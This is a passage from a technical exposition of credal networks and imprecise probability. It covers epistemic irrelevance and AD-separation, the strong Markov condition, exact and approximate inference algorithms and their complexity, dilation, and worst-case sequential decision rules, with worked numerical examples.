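| Contraction: from B, and C given B, to the pair | holds | can fail | holds | can fail |
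| Intersection: from B given C, and C given B, to the pair | holds | can fail | can fail | can fail |

Without positive lower probabilities, even decomposition can fail in one direction. Suppose the urn example has no second coin and the person knows nothing about the kind of rule. Her probability of a red ball initially ranges from 1/3 to 2/3. Learning both the kind of rule and how the coin landed leaves that range unchanged, so the pair is irrelevant to the colour. Learning only that the urns differ makes the probability exactly 1/2. Cozman (2019), in *Graphoid Properties of Variants of Epistemic Independence Based on Regular Conditioning*, re-examined rules such as decomposition under definitions whose conditioning discards distributions that give the observed event probability zero.

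Cozman and Walley prove that the direct version of contraction holds if the conditional distributions in its second premise are exact. In the chain, if the probabilities of z given each combination of w, x and y were exact, W would be irrelevant to Z given X in any set that satisfied the Markov condition. This result does not apply to the experts' set because its probabilities for z are ambiguous.

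The failure of intersection affects how one draws a graph. In another of Cozman and Walley's examples, three coins are each fair on their own, but the tosses may influence one another in an unknown way. The only limit is that any result of one toss has probability at least 1/3 given the results of the other two. Before we see any coin, the probability of heads on the third is exactly 1/2. After we see either of the other two, it ranges from 1/3 to 2/3, and seeing the remaining coin doesn't change that range.

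Each of the first two coins is therefore irrelevant to the third given the other, but the two together are relevant. A graph needs an arrow to the third coin from one of the first two, and it can be from either. When the order of the variables is fixed and all probabilities are positive, each variable has a single smallest set of parents under complete independence, but may have several under epistemic irrelevance.

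### A test with a direction

De Bock and de Cooman proved that epistemic irrelevance has a counterpart of d-separation if the credal set is the irrelevant natural extension. Researchers had doubted that one could exist because epistemic irrelevance violates contraction and symmetry. De Bock and de Cooman adapted earlier criteria by Moral and B. Vantaggi, and called their test AD-separation, with "A" for "asymmetric".

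The test for whether learning I could change beliefs about O when C is known checks each trail from I to O. Colliders work as in d-separation. Any other intermediate node in C blocks the trail only if the trail leaves it along an arrow pointing towards O. In d-separation, such a node also blocks the trail if its only outgoing arrow on the trail points towards I. A trail is also blocked if either of its ends is in C. The table shows the results of both tests for the basic arrangements of three variables.

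| Arrangement | d-separation | A irrelevant to C? | C irrelevant to A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain A → B → C, with B known | separated | guaranteed | not guaranteed |
| Fork A ← B → C, with B known | separated | guaranteed | guaranteed |
| Collider A → B ← C, with B unknown | separated | guaranteed | guaranteed |

AD-separation is harder to satisfy than d-separation, so it guarantees fewer irrelevancies. In the four-variable chain, AD-separation implies that W is irrelevant to Z given X. The irrelevant natural extension allows the probability of z given y to depend on w and x, as long as it stays within its interval. The bounds on the probability of z given x are 0.34 and 0.50, and also learning w or not-w does not change them.

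Irrelevance in the other direction is not guaranteed, and here Z is relevant to W given X. The probability of w given x ranges from about 0.027 to 0.097. The probability of z given x can be 0.50 if w is true and 0.34 if it is false, or the reverse, so learning z can multiply the odds of w by anything from 0.68 to 1.47. The probability of w given x and z therefore ranges from about 0.019 to 0.136. The experts' set had the opposite pattern, with Z irrelevant to W given X but W relevant to Z.

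De Bock and de Cooman's proof works directly with the gambles a person finds desirable and doesn't use contraction. It shows that the irrelevant natural extension has each of the required irrelevancies. Together, these irrelevancies obey every graphoid rule except symmetry. The result also covers partial information, such as learning that a variable with many values has one of two of them. But it holds only for the largest set that meets the Markov condition. The experts' set also meets that condition, yet it lacks an irrelevancy that AD-separation guarantees for the largest set, so anyone using a smaller set has to check the irrelevancy separately.

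The result does not settle whether d-separation implies epistemic independence in the largest set that meets the two-way Markov condition, a related question that Cozman raised in 2000. He called the question important and open, and noted that searching for a counterexample would be laborious because even simple networks give very complex sets.

### The strong Markov condition

Cozman considered two ways to make d-separation hold for epistemic independence. The first is to require credal networks to satisfy contraction. The usual proof of d-separation then works, provided that two sets with the same convex hull count as equivalent. He found this requirement convoluted and a little excessive, because it would impose d-separation on every extension of a network. He preferred a stronger Markov condition, which he motivated by a second problem with epistemic independence.

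That problem occurs in Walley's example of two variables, each with a probability between 0.4 and 0.5, where changing only the probability of y in each extreme point destroyed their epistemic independence. Cozman also describes it for a chain. Suppose W is the weather at a distant place, X is whether it rains locally, and Y is whether the airport is open. In the largest set that satisfies epistemic independence, an extreme point may combine a particular probability for the distant weather with particular probabilities for the rain and the airport. If a forecaster revises the probability for the distant weather, the modeller can't change only that number in the extreme point.

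The ordinary Markov condition concerns only what we learn about a variable's non-descendants. Cozman adds that, once we know the parents, changing our beliefs about the other non-descendants shouldn't affect our beliefs about the variable either. In his definition of a belief change with respect to Y, we write an extreme point of the joint set as p(X | Y) · p(Y), keep p(X | Y), and replace p(Y) with any other distribution for Y. We then put the result back among the extreme points and take the convex hull. Under the strong Markov condition, each variable is epistemically independent of its non-descendants given its parents, and remains so after any sequence of belief changes with respect to those non-descendants.

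According to Theorem 3 of *Separation Properties*, a credal network with convex local sets satisfies the strong Markov condition if and only if each variable is strongly independent of its non-descendants given its parents. One direction is simple, because a variable that is independent of its non-descendants at every extreme point stays independent of them when their distribution is replaced.

The other direction is a proof by contradiction, and the two-variable example shows how it works. Under one extreme point of the independent natural extension, y has probability 1/2 if x is true and 2/5 if x is false. Use belief changes to give x a probability of exactly 1/2 at every extreme point. At the extreme point in question, the probability of x given y is then

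(1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 2/5) = 5/9.

The probability of x is exactly 1/2 before y is known, so learning y changes the beliefs about x, which contradicts epistemic independence. The same argument rules out any extreme point at which a variable depends on its non-descendants once its parents are known. This follows from choosing an exact distribution for the parents and other non-descendants and applying Bayes' rule.

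Together with Theorem 1, this result means that the strong extension is the largest joint set satisfying the strong Markov condition. Cozman concludes that strong extensions can now be justified without assuming ordinary independence. Before that, the main arguments for strong independence assumed either that a correct distribution made the variables independent or that experts had agreed to consider only such distributions. Cozman instead starts from epistemic independence and derives independence at each extreme point. The strong extension is also practical because d-separation holds and one can revise a local set without changing the others.

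Cozman admits a weakness in the definition of a belief change, which still refers to individual distributions because it alters one extreme point at a time. Someone who regards the whole set as her belief may have no separate opinion at each extreme point to revise. Cozman suggests that later work should define belief changes in terms of sets. The proof needs only a mild kind of change, in which a person adopts one exact distribution for the parents and other non-descendants, but even then she has to keep the conditional probabilities of each extreme point fixed.

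The proof also depends on epistemic independence in both directions. In the example, after the probability of x is set to exactly 1/2, the probability of y still ranges from 0.4 to 0.5 whether x is true, false or unknown. X therefore remains irrelevant to Y, and the contradiction arises only because Y has become relevant to X. Anyone who thinks, as De Bock does, that a missing arrow should express irrelevance in only one direction can accept the idea behind belief changes without having to accept strong independence.

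Free choice at every node comes from taking the largest set, not from strong independence alone, as Cozman's example of a repeated experiment shows. If all the repetitions have the same local set, the strong extension includes every way of choosing an extreme point separately for each one. He stresses that this assumes only that the repetitions are independent, not that the same distribution governs them all. The strong extension is therefore too large for several tosses of one coin. A belief change is inappropriate there too, because someone who revises the bias for the first toss has learned something about the second.

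## Computing the bounds

A query to a credal network names an event and possibly some observations, and asks for the lower and upper probability of the event given the observations. Under the strong extension, the lower probability is the smallest value of

P(event and observations) / P(observations)

over all distributions in the set that give the observations positive probability. The complete extension gives the same answer.

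The earlier car example, with intervals in place of exact probabilities, shows what this involves. A flat battery now has probability b, between 0.05 and 0.15, and an empty tank has probability t, between 0.05 and 0.20. Either fault still stops the car. The driver is late with probability h, between 0.7 and 0.9, if the car fails, and with probability l, between 0.1 and 0.2, if it starts. The graph is battery → car ← tank, with another arrow from car to late. Given only that the driver is late, the probability of a flat battery is

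bh / (bh + (1 − b)(th + (1 − t)l)).

### Why extreme points are enough

If we multiply out the brackets, no term contains the same letter twice. Such a polynomial is called multilinear, because it is linear in each letter when the others are fixed. With every letter but s fixed, the formula is a ratio of two linear functions, (α + βs) / (γ + δs). Its slope always has the sign of βγ − αδ, so the ratio rises, falls or stays constant over the whole interval. We can therefore move s to one end of its interval without raising the ratio. If we start at a minimum and do this for each letter in turn, we reach a minimum where every letter is at an endpoint.

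Mauá and Cozman prove more generally that each bound is always reached at some combination of extreme points of the local sets. The car example has four intervals, so it has 16 combinations of endpoints. The lower bound, 0.109, comes from b = 0.05, t = 0.20, h = 0.7 and l = 0.2. The upper bound, 0.531, comes from the opposite end of each interval.

Checking every combination soon becomes impossible, as in the earlier example of four variables with 3³⁰ combinations.

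The polynomial can also have too many terms to write down, since a sum over n yes-or-no variables can have 2ⁿ terms. De Campos and Cozman avoid this by introducing intermediate quantities, each with a short equation, like p(x) and p(y) in the earlier calculation of p(z) for the four-variable chain. The number of equations grows exponentially only with the treewidth, a measure of how far the graph is from being a tree. Multilinear solvers can then search for the answer, but Mauá and Cozman report that they are slow and numerically unstable.

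### The 2U algorithm

In 1998 Fagiuoli and Zaffalon published the 2U algorithm, a fast method for computing exact bounds under the strong extension when every variable has two values and the graph is a polytree, as the car graph is. A polytree, or singly connected graph, has no cycles even if we ignore the direction of the arrows, so at most one path joins any two nodes.

The algorithm adapts a method by Judea Pearl for Bayesian networks, which passes numbers along the arrows. For each variable X, it collects two quantities. The first, μ, is the probability of x given the observations that connect to X through its parents. The second, Λ, describes the observations that connect to X through its children. It is their probability if x is true divided by their probability if x is false. Bayes' rule combines the two:

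odds of x given all the observations = μ/(1 − μ) × Λ.

In a Bayesian network, μ and Λ are single numbers. The 2U algorithm replaces each with an interval, as follows.

1. At an observed variable without children, compute the lowest and highest ratio between the probabilities of the observation when its parent is true and when it is false. (If an observed variable has children or several parents, first add a dummy child that copies its value.)
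2. To find the interval for μ at a node, average the node's conditional probabilities over its parents' values. Use the ends of the parents' intervals and of the local intervals that give the lowest and the highest result.
3. To find the interval for Λ at a node, multiply the lower ends of the ratios from all its children, then the upper ends.
4. To pass information down to a child, combine μ with the ratios from the node's other children.
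5. To pass information up to a parent U, compute (Λr + 1 − r) / (Λr′ + 1 − r′), where r and r′ are the probabilities of x when U is true and when it is false, averaged over the other parents. Again, try only the ends of the intervals.
6. When every message has arrived, combine the lower ends of μ and Λ, then the upper ends.

In the car example, r is 1 because a flat battery always stops the car, and r′ is the probability that the tank is empty.

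| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Late to car: ratio for "car fails" | 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 | 0.9/0.1 = 9 |
| Tank to car: probability of an empty tank | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Car to battery: ratio for "battery flat" | 2.33 | 6.43 |
| Odds of a flat battery before the observation | 0.053 | 0.176 |
| Odds of a flat battery given a late driver | 0.123 | 1.134 |

The final odds correspond to probabilities of 0.109 and 0.531, the same as from checking all 16 combinations.

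The method needs a polytree because each message then depends on a separate part of the network, so one choice of probabilities can make all the messages extreme at once. If neglecting the car made both faults more likely, the probability of neglect would affect both the battery and the tank, and the worst value for one message might not be the worst for the other.

The method needs variables with two values because a message about such a variable, after rescaling, is a single number. Only the smallest and largest possible values of that number matter, however many combinations there are. A message about a variable with three values contains two numbers after rescaling, so the possible messages fill a region of the plane, and this region can gain corners at every step.

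### Exact methods for variables with more values

When variables have more than two values, exact methods discard combinations that cannot give the answer. Da Rocha and Cozman keep the local sets for different parent values separate for as long as possible, and after each step they remove every intermediate result that is a weighted average of others. They tested this on an 18-variable network about why a car starts, after giving two of the variables three values. The 15 variables relevant to the query had more than a billion combinations, but the method examined only 3,490. When all the variables have two values and the graph is a polytree, removing averages just means finding a minimum and a maximum, so the method is also fast.

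A later algorithm that Mauá and Cozman describe stores a pair of functions for each surviving partial choice, one for the probability of the observations together with the event and one for the probability of the observations without it. To find the upper bound, the algorithm discards a pair if another has at least as much probability with the event and no more without it. If it also discards pairs that are only slightly better than a remaining one, it gives an approximate answer whose error stays below a limit chosen in advance. In practice, this version performs about as well as the exact one.

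### Approximate bounds

Approximate methods can give a range that is too narrow or too wide. An inner approximation gives a range that lies inside the correct one, while an outer approximation gives a range that contains it.

Local search is a simple inner method. It starts with any choice from the local sets, then repeatedly improves the choice at one node while holding the others fixed, until no single change helps. It can stop before reaching the best value. Suppose two independent events each have probability between 0.3 and 0.6, and we want the highest probability that both occur or neither does. Setting both probabilities to 0.6 gives 0.52, and lowering just one of them to 0.3 reduces this to 0.46. A search that starts with both at 0.6 therefore stops immediately, although lowering both to 0.3 gives 0.58.

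In tests on random polytrees, *Inference in Polytrees with Sets of Probabilities* found that local search usually reached the exact answer. It paired the search with an outer method called A/R+, which handles each node exactly and summarises the result as one interval for each value. For one query on random networks with the same graph, the upper bound from A/R+ was wrong by 1% to 4% on average, compared with 15% to 38% for the older method it improves on. The two methods also make exact answers easier to find, because a search can skip any group of combinations whose outer bound is worse than an answer it already has. In one case with 3⁵⁰ combinations, the search examined only 4,634.

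Later researchers turned local search into a sequence of linear optimisation problems, one for each variable. This method can use local sets given as inequalities without listing their extreme points. Mauá and Cozman report preliminary experiments in which it was more accurate than earlier approximations, including an extension of 2U to general networks. According to *CREPO* (2021), an open repository for benchmarking such algorithms, approximations are necessary because credal networks can be hard to compute with even when their treewidth is small.

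Sangalli and colleagues tested a more recent outer method on chains, where the exact bounds are easy to compute. The method replaces each local set with a mass function, which divides a probability of 1 among single values and groups of values. A group's share can be split among its values in any way. In the four-variable chain, where the probability of w lies between 0.2 and 0.3, the mass function assigns 0.2 to w, 0.7 to not-w, and the remaining 0.1 to the group containing both.

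To find the lower bound on the probability of x, the method multiplies this undecided probability of 0.1 by 0.08, the product of the lowest probabilities of x with w (0.1) and without w (0.8). In the true worst case, all of the undecided probability goes to w and is multiplied by 0.1. The method's bound is therefore slightly lower than necessary, and the gap grows as the calculation is repeated along the chain.

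| Probability of | Exact bounds | Bounds from mass functions |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.590 to 0.760 | 0.588 to 0.762 |
| y | 0.424 to 0.541 | 0.389 to 0.576 |
| z | 0.354 to 0.525 | 0.328 to 0.553 |

The interval for z is about a third wider than it should be. For variables with more than two values, the choice of mass function also matters. In Sangalli and colleagues' example of a variable with four values, the correct lower bound is 0.52, but one mass function that matches all the intervals gives 0.54, which is too high to be safe. They prove that a particular mass function always gives safe bounds when the intervals meet a certain condition. They conclude that the resulting intervals are often too wide to be useful, even with refinements that tighten them.

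### How hard the problem is

Computer scientists measure a problem's difficulty by how the time needed to solve it grows with the size of the input. A problem is in the class P if an algorithm solves it in time that grows no faster than some power of the input's size. It is in NP if an algorithm can check a proposed solution that quickly. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a fast algorithm for any NP-hard problem would give fast algorithms for all of them. Most researchers think this is impossible.

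For a polytree under the strong extension, deciding whether an upper probability exceeds a given number is in NP, because one can check a proposed combination of extreme points with an ordinary Bayesian network calculation. Da Rocha and Cozman argued that the problem is also NP-hard. They encode the question of whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up to a target. For each number s, they create a variable that is certainly 0 under one extreme point and certainly s under the other, and further variables add up these values. The upper probability that the total equals the target is 1 if such a selection exists and 0 otherwise.

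This construction needs variables with as many values as the sum of the numbers in the list, so it doesn't apply to variables with three values. It also doesn't show that computing the bounds is hard with ordinary probability tables, because the tables become enormous when the numbers are large, and the selection problem is easy when they are small. Mauá and Cozman credit the first thorough analysis to a 2005 paper by de Campos and Cozman.

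*Probabilistic Inference in Credal Networks* (Mauá, de Campos and colleagues, 2014) proves the sharper result that inference on polytrees is NP-hard even if every variable with an ambiguous distribution has two values, every other variable has at most three, no node has more than two parents and every probability is positive. The proof encodes the problem of splitting a list of numbers into two groups with equal totals. A variable with three values starts with probability 1/3 on each. For each number in the list, an ambiguous yes-or-no variable determines which group the number joins. The number lowers the probability of the first value if it joins the first group, or of the second value if it joins the second, and the lost probability moves to the third value.

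The factors are chosen so that the third value is most probable when the two groups have equal sums. For the list 1, 2, 3, the best choice puts 3 in one group and 1 and 2 in the other, which gives the third value probability 2/3. The list 1, 1, 3 has no equal split, so the highest probability is only about 0.663. Computing the upper probability accurately enough therefore shows whether an equal split exists.

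For general graphs the problem is harder still. It is NP^PP-hard, which roughly means that solving it requires searching through many candidates, and checking each one requires a large count, like the sums in a Bayesian network. This holds even if all the variables have two values and all the probabilities are positive.

The table gives the results of Mauá and colleagues for the strong extension and the irrelevant natural extension, which is the largest set of distributions allowed when missing arrows mean epistemic irrelevance.

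| Graph and query | Strong extension | Irrelevant natural extension |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, no observations | in P | in P |
| Tree, with observations | NP-hard | in P |
| Polytree, two values per variable | in P (2U) | unknown in 2014 |
| Polytree, up to three values per variable | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Any graph | NP^PP-hard | NP^PP-hard |

Under the strong extension, inference is NP-hard even on a tree in which only the root has three values and the root's distribution is exact. If the root had two values, the 2U algorithm would solve the problem.

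Guaranteed approximation is also hard in general. De Campos and Cozman showed that, unless P equals NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a maximum error on all polytrees under the strong extension. If the treewidth and the number of values per variable both stay below fixed limits, the algorithm that discards nearly equivalent pairs can guarantee a maximum error, and its running time grows polynomially with the size of the network and the inverse of the permitted error.

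### Queries on which the two readings agree

The irrelevant natural extension contains the strong extension, so its bounds are at least as wide. *On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks* proves that the two extensions give the same bounds for some useful queries on hidden Markov models, in which a chain of hidden states evolves over time and each state produces an observation. For example, the bounds are equal when the query is about the last state and the observations come from earlier ones.

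The proof works backwards from the last state. At each node, the worst choice of local distribution depends only on the value of the node's parent, because everything that comes later depends on the past only through the current state. The irrelevant natural extension also lets this choice depend on earlier variables, but this does not lower the minimum or raise the maximum. Mauá and colleagues extend the result to trees without observations and to any query on a fork with one parent and any number of children, such as a disease and its symptoms.

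When the query concerns an earlier time than the evidence, the bounds can differ, as they did in the four-variable chain. In an example adapted from the two papers, a machine works on Monday with probability 3/4 and stays in the same state on Tuesday with probability 3/4. On Monday an inspector reports its state, correctly with probability 3/4. On Tuesday an alarm sounds with probability 1/4 to 1/2 if the machine works and 1/2 to 3/4 if it is faulty. The query is the probability that the inspector reported "working", given that the alarm sounded.

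The lower bound is 4/7, about 0.57, under the strong extension. It is 13/28, about 0.46, under the irrelevant natural extension, because the alarm's probability may also vary with the report within its allowed range. A person who uses the lower bound would accept an even bet on "working" under the strong extension but not under the irrelevant natural extension.

### The tree algorithm for epistemic irrelevance

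The algorithm of De Cooman and colleagues handles trees with observations, a case that is NP-hard under the strong extension. It searches for the highest price μ at which buying a ticket has a lower expectation of at least zero. The ticket pays 1 if the event occurs, and the purchase is called off unless the observations occur. This highest μ is the lower probability of the event given the observations.

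In the machine example, the calculation starts at the alarm and goes back to Monday's state. Given that the machine works on Monday, the lowest probability of an alarm on Tuesday is 3/4 × 1/4 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 5/16, and the highest is 9/16. Given that it is faulty on Monday, the probability ranges from 7/16 to 11/16.

If the report was "working", the ticket gains 1 − μ, and the worst case for the buyer is that the alarm rarely sounds, since silence cancels the deal. If the report was "faulty", the ticket loses μ, and the worst case is that the alarm often sounds. The algorithm therefore multiplies gains by the lower probability of the observations and losses by the upper one. Averaging over the two reports and the two Monday states gives a lower expectation of

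(52(1 − μ) − 60μ) / 256,

which is zero at μ = 13/28.

Multiplying gains and losses by different probabilities is valid because the irrelevant natural extension lets the alarm's probability depend on the report. Under the strong extension, the same choice of probability for the alarm must apply in both cases, and these shared choices become hard to coordinate when there are many branches. The tree algorithm avoids this problem, so it needs only a lower and an upper probability of the observations for each value of a node, however many values there are. Its running time is therefore proportional to the number of nodes.

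The method is even simpler for chains without observations. Suppose a working machine breaks down each day with probability 0.1 to 0.2, and a broken one is repaired with probability 0.5 to 0.6. If u is the upper probability that the machine is broken today, the upper probability for tomorrow is 0.2(1 − u) + 0.5u. Repeating this step, the upper probability converges to 2/7, and the corresponding calculation for the lower probability converges to 1/7, whatever the machine's initial state. De Cooman, De Bock and Van Camp give a general theorem of this kind in *Recent advances in imprecise-probabilistic graphical models*, under which the bounds for a chain that follows the same rules at every step converge to a limit that does not depend on the initial state.

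The algorithm requires a tree, in which no node has more than one parent, and observations with positive lower probability. Mauá and colleagues show that colliders are enough to make the problem hard, using networks in which nothing is known about the parentless variables and every other local distribution is exact. Whatever the joint distribution of the parentless variables, the probability of a later event is an average of its probabilities under their possible combinations of values. This average is smallest when a single combination has probability 1. The strong extension also allows that distribution, so it gives the same bounds as epistemic irrelevance. The polytree in the proof about splitting a list is a network of this kind, so computing its bounds is NP-hard under epistemic irrelevance too.

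## Learning and choosing with a set that a graph represents

If a person updates each distribution in her set by Bayes' rule, the bounds computed in the last section become her new beliefs after the observations. This method needs a convention for distributions that gave the evidence probability zero, and it can make her beliefs less precise whatever she observes.

### Evidence that some members rule out

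The usual convention is to discard members of the set that give the evidence probability zero, which *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) does to avoid undefined ratios. A more cautious convention, which follows from Walley's natural extension, applies whenever the lower probability of the evidence is zero. The person's earlier beliefs then place no limits on her new ones, so any event that the evidence neither implies nor rules out has lower probability 0 and upper probability 1.

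Suppose someone draws a marble from Ellsberg's urn, sees that it is blue, puts it back and draws again. The first draw rules out only the urn with no blue marbles. Under the first convention, the probability that the second marble is blue ranges from 1/90 to 2/3, and the probability that it is red is still 1/3. Under the cautious convention, the probability of red ranges from 0 to 1, although every possible urn contains thirty red marbles.

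The cautious convention follows from betting prices, though it looks absurd here. A person might be offered a bet on a red second marble that is called off unless the first is blue. If the urn has no blue marbles, this bet is certain to be off and is worth nothing. Its lower expectation is therefore never above zero, however favourable its terms, so her prices don't commit her to accepting it. Someone who thinks of her set as a list of candidate urns has no reason to be so cautious. The two conventions agree if every number in a network's tables lies strictly between 0 and 1, because every observation then has positive lower probability.

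### Evidence that widens the bounds

In the three-urn example, seeing the second ball widened the range for the first ball, whatever the second ball's colour. This is called dilation, which occurs when the original range lies strictly inside the new one for every possible observation. Pedersen and Wheeler's *Demystifying Dilation* discusses a simpler case, the "mystery coin", at length.

Someone tosses two coins independently. Coin Y is fair, and coin X lands heads with probability p, which is known only to lie between 0.1 and 0.9. A person who sees neither coin hears an announcement, Z, of whether they match. Both coins land heads with probability 0.5p and both land tails with probability 0.5(1 − p), so they match with probability 0.5 for every p. The probability that Y landed heads is 0.5p / 0.5 = p given a match and 1 − p given a mismatch.

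| Value of p | Match | Y heads | Y heads, given a match | Y heads, given a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Range | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.9 |

Before the announcement, the person's probability for heads on the fair coin is exactly 0.5. Afterwards it ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, whichever announcement she hears.

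Geiger and colleagues' test for which tables matter, applied to the graph X → Z ← Y, shows where the ambiguity comes from. Before the announcement, the collider at Z separates X's table from Y, so not knowing p doesn't affect Y's probability. Hearing Z opens the trail from X's table through X and Z to Y. In any set that satisfies the DAG condition, an observation can turn an event's exact probability into a range only if the event is connected to some ambiguous table after the observation.

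An open trail does not always cause dilation. Suppose the doctor with the flu graph knows that exactly 10% of patients have flu, and her ranges for fever are still 60% to 90% with flu and 5% to 15% without. Learning that a patient has a fever moves the probability of flu from 0.1 to a range of 0.31 to 0.67, and learning that the patient has no fever moves it to a range of 0.012 to 0.050. Her beliefs become less precise in both cases, but neither range contains 0.1 because she knows that fever is evidence for flu. With the mystery coin, the person doesn't know whether a match is evidence for or against heads.

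Seidenfeld and the statistician Larry Wasserman proved that if an observation dilates an event, the two are negatively correlated under any distribution in the set that gives the event its lower probability given the observation, and positively correlated under any that gives it its upper probability given the observation. For the coins, these are the distributions with p = 0.1 and p = 0.9. Dilation therefore cannot occur if the event and the observation are independent under every distribution in the set, which d-separation guarantees under the DAG condition.

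Pedersen and Wheeler proposed a condition of this kind that they thought was necessary and sufficient. It requires the right correlation for every distribution that gives, or comes close to giving, one of the new bounds. Nielsen and Stewart (2021) show in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation* that it is necessary but not sufficient. In their counterexample, an event has probability 5/8 under one distribution and 1/4 under another. After one of two possible observations, these become 3/11 and 5/6. The observation lowers the event's probability under the first distribution and raises it under the second, as the condition requires. But the lower bound over the whole set rises from 0.25 to about 0.27, so this is not dilation. This can happen because a correlation compares a distribution's new probability with its own old one, while dilation compares the new bounds with the old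 bounds. The two comparisons agree when every distribution in the set gives the event the same original probability, as with the fair coin.

### Whether dilation is a defect

Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, point out that dilation conflicts with a result by Frank Ramsey and I. J. Good. They showed that a person with a single distribution who maximises expected payoff never loses, in expectation, by getting free information before making a final choice. Someone who expects dilation may prefer to choose without the information, even when it is free.

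The philosopher Roger White considers the mystery coin a decisive counterexample to imprecise beliefs because he thinks that learning that a fair coin matches a coin about which one knows nothing can't teach anyone about the fair coin. Joyce and Seidenfeld reply that the announcement is highly relevant evidence. Anyone who thought X was probably heads would take a match as evidence that Y was heads, and anyone who thought X was probably tails would conclude the opposite. A person with no opinion about X doesn't know which way the evidence points, and the wide range reflects this.

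Pedersen and Wheeler blame the most striking examples of dilation on confusions about independence, and they do not consider dilation a defect in the theory. They call dilation "proper" if the set correctly represents what the person knows about how the events are related, and "improper" if it doesn't. If she knows that one event is epistemically irrelevant to another, her set should reflect that, and the dilation then disappears. In their view, Joyce is right that the fair coin and the announcement are dependent, White can be right that the announcement is irrelevant to her estimate, and a consistent set can express both claims.

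Such a combination is possible when the event's own probability is ambiguous, as with the hull of the mint's low and high distributions. It is not possible for the fair coin if irrelevance means that both bounds stay at 0.5. Every distribution in the set would have to give Y probability 0.5 after either announcement. Two heads would then be as probable as two tails, and the two ways to mismatch would also be equally probable. X lands heads in one of the two matching cases and one of the two mismatching cases, so its probability of heads would be exactly 0.5, and it could not be a mystery coin. The person must accept either the dilation or an exact probability for X.

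Other authors change the updating rule. The philosopher Henry Kyburg always uses the most precise estimate available, which avoids dilation but conflicts with Bayes' rule. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) gives dilation as one reason to study rules that allow the opposite effect, in which every possible observation narrows the range. Updating each member by Bayes' rule can't do this when there are finitely many possible observations. Under any member, the original probability of an event is an average of its probabilities after each observation. The member with the highest original probability therefore gives at least as high a probability after some observation, so the upper bound can't fall in every case. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* compares narrowing the range in every case to creating knowledge out of thin air.

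### Choosing by the worst case

Whether dilation does any harm depends on how a person chooses. The best-known rule for sets of distributions is maximin expected utility, which Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*, credits to a 1989 paper by the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler. It gives an option f the value

V(f) = the minimum, over all p in K, of Σ p(s) · u(f(s)),

where s ranges over the possible states of the world, f(s) is the outcome of f in state s, and u(f(s)) is the utility of that outcome. The person picks the option with the highest value, so this is the rule, already used several times, of choosing the highest lower expectation.

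In Ellsberg's problem, the rule chooses bets I and IV, as many people do. This violates the sure-thing principle, which says that a choice between two options should not depend on what they pay in cases where they pay the same. Bets I and II both pay $0 if the marble is yellow. Raising that payoff to $100 turns them into bets III and IV, and the rule's preference reverses.

Critics find the rule too cautious. If nothing is known about the proportion of black balls in an urn, and the set therefore contains every probability of black from 0 to 1, the rule ranks a bet on black from this urn below a bet on black from an urn with one black ball and 99 white ones. Hill replies that the set need not match the objective information, since a person's beliefs may go beyond it. But he also describes a result that implies the set reflects a person's attitude to uncertainty as well as her beliefs. If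 two people follow the rule and have the same utilities, one is more averse to uncertainty than the other exactly when her set contains the other's. This doesn't affect the graph under the DAG condition, because a graph that represents the larger set also represents the smaller one.

### Plans and later choices

Suppose the person in the mystery-coin example cares only about expected dollars. After hearing the announcement, she must choose between a ticket that pays $100 if coin Y landed heads and a sure $40. Before the announcement, she can compare four plans.

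| Plan | Expected payoff | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Take the ticket after either announcement | $50 | $50 |
| Take the $40 after either announcement | $40 | $40 |
| Take the ticket only after a match | $20 + $50p | $25 |
| Take the ticket only after a mismatch | $70 − $50p | $25 |

By the worst-case rule, the best plan is to take the ticket whatever she hears. But the ticket's expected payoff is $100p after a match and $100(1 − p) after a mismatch. Either could be as low as $10, so by the same rule she takes the $40 in both cases. She is certain to end up with $40, although she knew beforehand that the ticket's expected payoff was $50.

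If she plans before the announcement, the same p applies whether or not the coins match, so a p that lowers the plan's value after a match raises it after a mismatch. When she chooses after the announcement, the worst case is p = 0.1 if the coins match and p = 0.9 if they don't, although no single coin could have both values.

Kikuti, Cozman and Shirota Filho (2010), in *Sequential decision making with partially ordered preferences*, distinguish several ways of handling such conflicts. A resolute person commits to the best plan and takes the ticket. A myopic person makes the same plan and then abandons it. A consequentialist considers only what remains to be decided and foresees how she will choose later. If she can take the ticket before the announcement, she will pay up to $10 to do so. She would then be paying to avoid relevant information, the same drawback of the rule that arose with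 Elga's bets. Kikuti and colleagues choose the consequentialist norm, partly because a resolute person has to compare every complete plan at the start, which is usually impractical.

They also note that rules such as E-admissibility never rule out a later act that belongs to a permissible plan. In the example, the ticket remains permissible after either announcement, because it is better for some values of p. But the $40 is permissible too, and if she takes it whichever announcement she hears, she follows a plan that was $10 worse under every distribution in her set.

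### Rectangular sets

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed in 2003 that worst-case choices agree with the best plan if the set is rectangular. A set is rectangular if it contains every distribution formed by taking the probabilities of the possible observations from one member and, for each observation separately, the conditional probabilities from any member. Whether a set is rectangular depends on the order in which the person learns things.

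The mystery-coin set is not rectangular. Every distribution in it gives a match probability 0.5, and the probabilities of heads on Y given a match and given a mismatch always add up to 1. Combining the conditional probability given a match when p = 0.1 with the one given a mismatch when p = 0.9 gives a distribution outside the set, in which Y lands heads with probability 0.1 in both cases. This distribution is in the rectangular hull, the smallest rectangular set that contains the original set. Under the hull, always taking the ticket has a worst case of $10 and the best plan is to take the $40, so the plan now agrees with the later choice.

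We can also describe this with a graph whose arrow follows the order of learning, Z → Y. The table for Z is exact, and Y has two local sets, one after a match and one after a mismatch, each ranging from 0.1 to 0.9. The original set links the choices from these two sets, while the rectangular hull allows any combination of them. In general, if a graph has arrows from every earlier variable to every later one, free choice at each node makes the complete extension rectangular for that order.

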